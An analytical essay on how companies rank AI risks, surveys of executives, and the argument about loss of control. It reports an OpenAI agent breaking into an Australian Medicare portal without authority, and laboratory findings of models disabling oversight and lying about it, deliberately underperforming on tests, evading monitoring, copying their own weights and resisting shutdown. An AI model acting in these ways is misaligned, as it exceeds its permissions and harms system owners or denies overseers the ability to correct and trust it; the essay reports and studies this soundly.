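# How organisations rank AI risks, and where loss of control falls

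## What counts as an AI risk to a company, and what loss of control means

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) track the ways it could harm them. A chatbot can give a customer a wrong answer, an employee can paste confidential data into the wrong tool, and a fraudster can clone the chief executive's voice. Some researchers and governments add a more serious risk, that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems and be unable to regain it. How a company ranks these risks matters because it tends to allocate money, staff and safeguards accordingly.

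The word "risk" has a broader meaning in research than in most company documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) help maintain, defines an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. That covers harm to anyone. A company's list usually covers what could lose it money, customers, legal standing or the ability to operate, and includes harm to outsiders when that harm could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants hurts the applicants first, and becomes a company risk because they can sue. Loss of control is hard to fit into such a list because most of the people it would hurt may have no dealings with the company.

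### Loss of control, misalignment and unintended action

The usual reference for the term "loss of control" is the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording clearly includes cases where people know how to regain control but would cause serious harm by doing so, for instance by switching off computing infrastructure that hospitals and banks depend on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely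 costly" and "impossible", and treats the definition as covering only catastrophes. Strictly, though, the definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, and Bengio and colleagues add that the scenarios vary in severity, with human extinction the most extreme.

Most AI failures in companies today are much smaller than loss of control. Some involve an AI agent, which is a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself using tools such as email, code or databases. For example, a retailer might ask its agent to tidy up duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes 4,000 genuine ones. An engineer cuts off its access and restores the records from a backup the same afternoon. This is an unintended action, because the system did something nobody authorised or meant it to do, and people recovered easily. Bengio and colleagues treat failures of this kind as a reliability problem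 and discuss them separately from loss of control.

Misalignment is one possible cause of such an action. A misaligned system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system on a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. Or the system may learn the wrong goal even when the training is good. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

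The retailer's agent might have been misaligned in the first way, if its training rewarded it for keeping the number of duplicates low. It might also have misread a database field, or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a customer's message. The last case is misuse, which means a person deliberately using AI to do harm, and also includes fraud, hacking and weapons work. Each cause needs a different fix, so a company that records all three as "the AI went out of control" will have very little idea which one it needs.

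Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions that must all hold for this to happen, so misalignment alone is not enough. The systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, because they are misaligned or because somebody told them to. And people must have deployed them where they have, or can gain, the access to do damage. In the passive form, people lose control without any system resisting them, because they hand over so many important decisions to AI, out of trust or competitive pressure, that they can no longer take them back.

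Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think the harm could be severe enough to justify preparing for it even if it is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they examined could not cause loss of control, although some models had shown early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory tests, such as disabling simulated oversight and then making false statements about it. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so their conclusion does not cover the agents that companies have adopted since.

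Other writers use the term for much milder events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment as one possible source and sets no minimum cost of recovery. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes three degrees: "deviation", where both the harm and its persistence are low; "bounded" loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can stop it; and "strict" loss of control, where the harm is severe and hard to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses five levels, with corrective measures no longer working at the fifth, and expects the problem to build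 up gradually.

On the broad usage, the retailer's afternoon of missing records could count as a mild loss of control. The narrow meaning is more useful for a study of company priorities. Corporate risk lists already include small mishaps with agents, under names like "unintended action", but it is much less clear whether they include lasting loss of control at all. The graded scales do give one good reason not to draw the line too sharply, since a company may only learn which kind of event it is facing when it tries to stop it.

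### Developers and deployers

A company can be a developer or a deployer of AI. Developers train AI models. The most relevant developers here are the few, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. Deployers use models in their own work or products, and usually buy them from a developer. Banks, retailers, hospitals and airlines are mostly deployers. The roles overlap, since developers use their own models in-house and many deployers adapt the models they buy.

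A deployer sees the risks that arise in its own business. Bengio and colleagues list failures such as a system that cited a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers and legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents. The harm in such cases is specific, somebody complains, and the company can estimate the cost. A developer has to think about what every user of its model might do, and about the model itself. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company that buys the same model to summarise invoices has little reason to include biological weapons in its list of risks.

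The three conditions for loss of control also divide between developer and deployer. Capability and propensity come largely from training, which the developer controls and the deployer cannot inspect. The deployer partly controls the third condition, the deployment environment. Bengio and colleagues break this down into the importance of the systems the AI touches, the channels through which it can act, and its permissions, such as authority to run code or move money. An ordinary company's routine choices about access rights therefore affect loss of control, though the company probably does not use that term when making them.

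It is often unclear who is accountable for the result. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the ownership of AI systems as "ill-specified", leaving open whether the companies that develop them or the customers that buy them should be accountable. Buyers also have less information than they did. The average score on an index of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and on what happens after release.

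### How a company manages a risk

Most large companies put all their risks, including those from AI, through the same cycle. Staff first identify what could go wrong, using workshops, audits and past incidents. They may describe a risk as a matter of compliance, reputation, misuse or loss of control, and this description affects how the company handles it afterwards. They then score the risk, typically from one to five each for likelihood and impact, and place it on a grid called a risk matrix.

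Next, management assigns the risk an owner, a named person who must answer for it. Stanford HAI gives the example of a platform that names an owner for its recommendation system, sets thresholds for harm and documents who may approve a release. The owner then chooses whether to drop the activity, add safeguards, pass the cost to an insurer or supplier, or accept the risk. Finally, the owner reports to senior managers and sometimes the board. A listed company must also tell investors about material risks, meaning those important to a reasonable investor. The cycle repeats every quarter or year.

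The working document of this cycle is the risk register, a list with one entry per risk. An invented entry for an online retailer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The customer-service agent issues refunds that company policy does not allow |
| Causes | Model error; vague instructions; hidden instructions in a customer's message |
| Consequences | Direct losses, fraud, complaints |
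| Score before treatment | Likelihood 4 × impact 3 = 12 out of 25 |
| Owner | Head of customer operations |
| Treatment | Human approval for refunds above $100; daily review of the log; a switch that cuts off the agent's access |
| Score after treatment | Likelihood 3 × impact 2 = 6 out of 25 |
| Next review | End of the quarter |

The entry works because the retailer has refund records to score from, a manager with authority over the process, and an off switch. Loss of control means, by definition, that the switch fails or that using it has consequences nobody can easily bear. There are no recorded cases from which to estimate its likelihood, and the head of customer operations has no say over how the supplier trains its models. A careful risk manager could still write an entry for loss of control, but would have to guess at several of the fields or name someone else as the owner.

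### How wide the field of AI risks is

A company compiling a risk register can draw on a repository by Slattery and colleagues, who searched the research literature and consulted experts for documents that classify AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 such documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table gives each domain's share of the risks and the share of the documents that mention it.

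| Domain | Examples | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased hiring or lending; abusive output | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data; attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading answers | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
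| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Job losses, concentrated power, energy use | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, misalignment, dangerous capabilities | 26% | 78% |

None of the 24 subdomains is called "loss of control". It falls mainly under the subdomain for AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which covers misalignment and its possible consequences, such as resistance to shutdown. This subdomain contains 7% of the risks and appears in 49% of the documents. A second subdomain, on dangerous capabilities such as deception and self-copying, contains 5% of the risks, though part of it concerns people who might use those capabilities as weapons. The passive form of loss of control falls under loss of human agency and autonomy, which contains 3% and also includes more personal worries, such as people ceasing to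 think for themselves.

Loss of control is spread across several of the repository's categories, but it is not an obscure subject. More documents discuss AI with conflicting goals than discuss false or misleading information (37%), although 56% cover the neighbouring subdomain of systems that lack capability or robustness. The repository also classifies risks by cause, and there misuse ranks ahead. The most common combination, at 18% of risks, is a human acting intentionally after deployment. AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment accounts for 14%. AI causing harm after deployment as the expected result of pursuing a goal, which is the combination nearest to active loss of control, accounts for 5%.

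These percentages reflect what authors chose to write about. Slattery and colleagues did not rate the likelihood or severity of any risk, so a company cannot use the table to rank its risks. It can use the 24 subdomains as a checklist, as they recommend. The average document in their collection covers only eight subdomains, so a company that copies its list from any single source will probably miss most of them.

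### What evidence there is about companies' views

Surveys are the most direct source on company priorities. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey polled business leaders in 2024 and 2025, across many regions and industries but not in China. Survey respondents choose from options that someone else wrote, so a respondent worried about losing control of AI may find no option for it, or may choose "unintended action" and mean something far larger.

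Companies write regulatory filings more carefully and guardedly because the filings carry legal weight. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) studied over 30,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. They caution that companies need only disclose risks that are material to the business or its investors, and that fear of liability may discourage them from admitting technical weaknesses. If a filing doesn't mention a risk, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody in the company is worried about it.

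Developers also publish policies called frontier safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and state what they will do when a model reaches them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks are public commitments, written with governments, customers and rivals in mind.

Incident records list failures that have happened and been noticed. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. The difference is largely due to method, and Stanford HAI notes that the hand-checked database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Both may miss an AI agent's mistake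 if the company fixes it quietly.

None of these sources directly records what executives think. The closest evidence would be risk registers and the minutes of meetings about them, but companies very rarely publish either, and even a leaked register would show only what someone was willing to write down.

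## Describing a risk: compliance, reputation, misuse and loss of control

Managing a risk starts with describing it, and staff can describe the same event in several ways. Each description, or framing, implies a cause, a victim, a certain kind of evidence and a usual remedy. A company typically sends a compliance problem to its lawyers and a reputation problem to its communications team, and the two teams look for different things.

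Part of the vocabulary comes from research on AI policy. By 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structure, which covers the pressures and incentives that make harm more likely whoever takes that step. One of their examples is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car's sensors detected the victim in time for it to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks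 into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions.

Unlike misuse and loss of control, compliance and reputation concern the consequences for the company more than how the harm comes about, so the categories overlap. If a criminal uses a bank's chatbot to commit fraud, that is misuse, and it is also a compliance problem if the bank skipped a legally required check.

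| Framing | Assumed cause | Victim | Evidence that counts | Usual remedy | Grounds for stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The company broke a legal duty or cannot show that it met it | People the law protects; the company, through fines | Laws, contracts, logs, audit records | Controls, documentation, reports to regulators | The law forbids the use, or a regulator orders a halt |
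| Reputation | Conduct that outsiders dislike becomes public | The company and its investors | News coverage, complaints, lost customers | Apology, disclosure, a visible fix | Public anger costs more than the system earns |
| Misuse | A person uses AI to do harm | That person's targets | Signs of intent; tests of how much the system helps an attacker | Restrict access, block requests, prosecute | Safeguards cannot keep dangerous abilities from attackers |
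| Loss of control | A capable system acts against its developers' intentions and oversight fails | Potentially everyone | Tests of capability and behaviour; near misses | Better training and monitoring, fewer permissions, delay | Nobody can show that people could stop or correct the system |

These risks differ mainly in when a company has grounds to stop. A company can wait for a regulator's order or a public outcry before it withdraws a product, and often does. Waiting makes no sense for loss of control, since by definition people may be unable to stop the system once the harm is under way. The decision to stop then has to rest on tests and argument, which are easier to dispute than a court order.

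### The Medicare portal breach

A recent incident shows how much framing matters. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare website and obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in.

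OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. By 24 September the government had made the breach public, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

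### One breach under four framings

A compliance officer would first ask whether the agent's access broke the law, whether OpenAI had to report it, and by when. Australia apparently had no reporting rule written for AI incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an inquiry, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this created no reporting duty and set no start date.

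The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such offences usually depend on whether a company took reasonable precautions, which would matter here because OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional. Some experts wanted to go further, and The Nightly's *'Science fiction'* (2026) reported calls for urgent regulation of AI. Officials would have learned of the breach sooner under reporting rules. But those rules would not have explained why the agent broke in, and a company could follow all of them while its agents kept doing the same thing.

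The breach did not damage OpenAI's reputation for about three months, because the public did not know about it. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to guard against future attacks. Government staff had reputations to consider too, and their messages show they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

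An apology is a sensible response to anger about a delay. But a team that measures the problem by press coverage would ignore an identical breach that no journalist heard about, and would probably consider this one closed once the coverage stopped.

A security analyst who suspects misuse looks for an attacker with a motive. Technology firms tend to attribute AI harm to third parties, but nobody appears to have directed the agent at the portal, so there was no customer account to close and nobody obvious to prosecute. The analyst can still examine the website's weakness, which a criminal might also have found. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) takes this approach and asks who is responsible for keeping government systems secure.

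Describing the incident as a security problem may also have slowed the response. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" in its email, and Services Australia handled it as one, taking until 15 September to confirm the flaw. PM&C found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early on. An unread inbox caused some of the delay, but the wording of the email probably helped to keep the matter among security technicians for several more days.

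Researchers concerned with loss of control would ask whether the agent was pursuing an aim that nobody had intended or simply doing its research task without enough restrictions. They would also ask whether OpenAI could have stopped it in time if someone had been watching, and how many similar runs the review missed. On the strict definition this was an unintended action, since there is no sign that the agent resisted anyone or that OpenAI had difficulty regaining control. It still bears on the larger risk, because the agent got past a government website's protections without authority and OpenAI took nearly two months to find out. PM&C likewise judged the immediate cyber impact less significant than what the incident revealed about Australia's preparedness for more capable AI. It expects more such incidents, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since disclosed comparable ones outside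 Australia.

This framing gives no guidance on who should pay for repairs or what Services Australia should have fixed. It can also make an ordinary lapse sound more significant than it was. OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards a way to reach outside websites, and tighter permissions alone might have prevented the breach.

### The loss-of-control argument

The case for taking loss of control seriously is older than the Medicare breach and does not depend on it. It has four premises:

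1. Developers will build AI systems that can carry out long plans, evade monitoring and defeat attempts to stop them.
2. Training does not fully fix the aims of such systems, so some of them will pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. Human oversight will not reliably catch this in time.
4. People will be unable to undo some of the resulting harm.

If all four are true, building such systems with present methods risks a permanent loss of control, and developers need to deal with that risk before they build or deploy the systems.

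The usual philosophical version of the argument, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, requires an AI system that improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, until it far exceeds people at planning and persuasion. Bengio and colleagues do not assume such an explosion of intelligence. They list narrower abilities that would matter, including a system's ability to deceive, evade oversight and copy itself to other machines. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code and parameters to new servers, although models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks for renting computing power. The length of task that agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

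In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also judged that agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Four months later, the Medicare agent failed at one website and succeeded at another. This is only one case, but it suggests that their judgement was already becoming outdated.

The premise about aims starts from the fact that developers train these systems on examples and feedback. A model can learn the wrong lesson from training that looked sound, as the coin experiment in the previous section showed. Swoboda and colleagues compare the difficulty of specifying an aim to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat.

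A mistaken aim would matter little if engineers could always correct it. The reason to expect an AI system to resist correction is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged, are useful for almost any final goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to minimise its cloud computing costs. The agent cannot do so after an engineer switches it off, so a plan that avoids this scores better than one that does not. This reasoning requires a system that plans far enough ahead, and consistently enough, to take the switch into account, but it does not require consciousness or a survival instinct.

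There is a good deal of laboratory evidence that oversight is limited. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Training against such behaviour reduces but does not eliminate it, and sometimes the model learns to evade the monitoring instead. The United Nations (2026) announced in July that its scientific panel on AI had found current safeguards unable to keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel also warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and said that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs this panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two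 assessments are not fully independent.

The case for acting early depends on the premise that the harm could be irreversible. Companies usually improve safety by investigating failures and fixing the causes. That works if the company survives the failure and can still change the AI system. It would not work if the system had copied itself to machines that nobody could find, or if shutting it down meant cutting off hospitals and banks.

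The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubt about each can make it unlikely. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 50%, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Someone who gives each 10% arrives at one in 10,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people can follow the same argument and disagree about whether the risk deserves any money.

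### Objections and replies

Many critics reject the premise about capability. In an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Supporters of the argument reply that the abilities it requires are mostly extensions of ones that developers are already trying to build, such as working for long periods without help. This answers the charge that the abilities are fanciful, but it doesn't show that they will reach the necessary level. Breaking into one poorly protected website is still very far from defeating a determined effort to shut a system down.

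Mitchell also doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that understanding a value differs from acting on it, as a successful fraudster understands honesty but doesn't practise it. Only experiments on actual models can show whether training produces systems that act on human values or merely understand them. Good behaviour in these tests is reassuring only to the extent that the models cannot tell they are being tested.

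Critics also say that the laboratory evidence is contrived. The models that disabled simulated oversight, for example, did so after researchers told them to pursue a goal "at all costs". Such results show what a model can do under pressure, but give little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues accept much of this, and note that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Supporters answer that a well-hidden failure would not appear in the evidence at all. They need to be careful with that answer, because if both the presence and the absence of bad behaviour support the argument, no result could count against it. A better reply is to name results that would lower the risk, such as monitors that reliably catch deliberately planted misbehaviour.

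Some people think the real danger is human misuse, because AI systems do what someone builds or tells them to do. Bengio and colleagues agree that a person could direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that less human control would be better. This possibility strengthens the loss-of-control argument in one respect, because the second premise could then hold even if training had not gone wrong. It also affects the remedy, because a perfectly obedient system would be no protection against the person giving it orders.

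The most serious objection is probably that people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Engineers can halt training, managers can withhold permissions, and governments can order a shutdown. The objection is convincing for failures that develop slowly and in plain view, but weaker when the failure is hidden or the people at the checkpoint have reasons not to act. Uber's engineers switched off a working emergency brake. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone noticed it. In both cases people could have intervened, but competition or the volume of activity got in the way.

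### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Another objection concerns the effect of making the argument, whether or not it is true. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people assess extreme risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial argued that such talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

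Several well-known critics also see talk of existential risk as a distraction from AI's current harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards it as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use distant risks to appear concerned about safety while they avoid dealing with the harm they already cause. The view has had some support inside the industry too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention.

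Scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the other side, as do the AI researchers and chief executives who signed a May 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. They do not generally deny the present harms. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks) looked for evidence that one concern displaces the other. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that warnings of catastrophe caused the growth. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. They add that more investment could as easily pay for work on current harms.

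Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim on the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

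The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A dash means that the published results give no estimate for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
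| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen, but only the rating of their impact in Study 2 did. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Both effects in Study 1 and the rise in existential concern in Study 3 remained significant after the correction. In Study 3, participants in every group also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

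The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They cannot settle the dispute, because the critics' complaint is largely about institutions. A parliament's time and a company's safety budget are limited in any given year, whereas people can become more concerned about two problems at once, and participants in these studies did not have to divide a budget between them.

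There is also some evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't get much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find little in such messages that connects to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A risk manager who wants money to restrain AI agents may well get further by describing a deleted customer database than by describing the end of human control. The resulting budget would probably pay for backups and access limits, which help with both problems, but not for research into what the agent's training had taught it to pursue.

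## Listing the risks: what executives name in surveys

Once staff have described a risk, someone has to decide whether it goes on the company's list. McKinsey, with Stanford HAI, ran the most detailed recent survey of people involved in these decisions. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. All respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment.

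McKinsey asked respondents which of 15 risks they considered relevant and which their organisation was actively mitigating. The table shows the results that Stanford HAI published. The mitigation gap is the share of respondents who considered a risk relevant minus the share whose organisation was mitigating it, in percentage points. The last column comes from the previous round of the survey, which Stanford HAI dates to 2024.

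| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap | Relevant, previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 60% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 66% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 63% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 60% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 57% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | not an option |
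| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 | 45% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 40% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 34% |
| Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 9 | not an option |
| Workforce displacement | 16% | 11% | 5 | 20% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 | 16% |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 | 11% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 | 6% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 | 7% |

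Companies managed most of the top risks long before they bought AI. Banks and retailers already had security teams, privacy officers and copyright lawyers. Inaccuracy is newer in this form, but anyone who uses a chatbot for a week will run into it. Reputation ranks only seventh, possibly because reputational damage usually results from another risk on the list. A respondent who worries about a chatbot embarrassing the company may tick "inaccuracy" instead.

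McKinsey's 15 options do not include loss of control. The nearest is "autonomous/unintended system actions", which came sixth the first time McKinsey offered it. The label is a little odd, since companies buy agents to act autonomously and only the unintended actions are a problem. McKinsey's examples are systems that take unintended actions, misuse tools or operate "beyond appropriate guardrails". The retailer's agent that deleted genuine customer records would fit that description.

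Most of the 44% who ticked unintended actions were presumably thinking of wrong payments, deleted files and emails that an agent should not have sent. Some may have had in mind something much worse, such as a lasting loss of control over powerful AI systems, but probably not many. It is hard to picture that happening without endangering anyone, and only 7% of respondents called physical safety a relevant risk. Even if all of them also ticked unintended actions, at least 37 of the 44 percentage points came from people who did not.

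### What the mitigation gap measures

Unintended actions have the widest mitigation gap in the survey, at 15 points, with 44% of organisations worried about them and 29% doing something about them. The published figures don't show whether the same organisations gave both answers, so dividing 29 by 44 does not give the share of worried organisations that are acting.

In the previous round, 6% of respondents considered physical safety a relevant AI risk, but 9% said they were mitigating it. The same division would give an impossible 150% of concerned organisations taking action. Evidently some organisations mitigate risks that they do not call relevant. They may do so because a regulator or an insurer requires it, or because they consider a risk irrelevant once they have it under control.

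The gap is really the difference between two groups:

gap = (share worried but not acting) − (share acting but not worried)

Neither group can be smaller than zero, so at least 15% of organisations considered unintended actions relevant and were not actively mitigating them, and the true figure could be much higher. The share of worried organisations that act could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the organisations that act are worried, to 66%, if all of them are. A share of 0% is arithmetically possible but very unlikely. For inaccuracy, the same calculation gives a range of 61% to 96%. The minimum is higher because two groups as large as 74% and 71% must overlap. McKinsey could show the actual shares by publishing a table that counts each combination of answers.

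A small gap can also mean that few people see the risk. The gap for physical safety is 2 points, but it could not have been more than 7, because so few people named the risk. Inaccuracy has nearly as small a gap because most organisations both worry about it and act on it. A company that has never thought about losing control of AI would not add to any gap for that risk.

In a random sample of 500, a result of 44% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and McKinsey did not describe its sample as random. The difference between unintended actions (15 points) and explainability (13) is therefore too small to show which is more neglected, but the difference between unintended actions and inaccuracy (3) is large enough to take seriously.

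McKinsey's article describes the gap as "especially pronounced" for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy, where the published shares give gaps of 11 and 10 points. That description fits the previous round better, when those gaps were 19 and 14 points and the intellectual property gap was the widest of all. Anyone who read only the article would miss that the widest gap is now for unintended actions.

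"Actively mitigated" also covers measures that take little effort, such as telling employees to check a chatbot's answers for inaccuracy. Limiting what an agent can do takes more work, because it means going through the agent's permissions system by system. Some of the difference between 71% and 29% may reflect how easy it is to do something that counts as mitigation. The survey did not measure whether the mitigations work.

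The same survey offers a little evidence on actual failures. Only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same share as in the previous round. Among them, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share rating their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. But 8% of 500 is about 40 organisations, so the 50% represents around 20 of them and the 18% about seven, and a handful of different answers would have changed these results considerably.

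### How a menu of answers shapes the result

Survey respondents tend to choose from the answers they are offered. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard a list of five issues and could add their own, 58% chose the economy and 8% gave an answer that was not on the list. Of those who were asked without a list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer outside the five.

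A list of AI risks probably works in a similar way. The previous round of McKinsey's survey did not list unintended actions as an option, and a year later 44% chose it. Some of that concern must have existed before the option was added. Loss of control is still not listed. If McKinsey added it, the result would certainly be higher than the present zero, but part of it might come from people who had never considered the risk until they saw the option.

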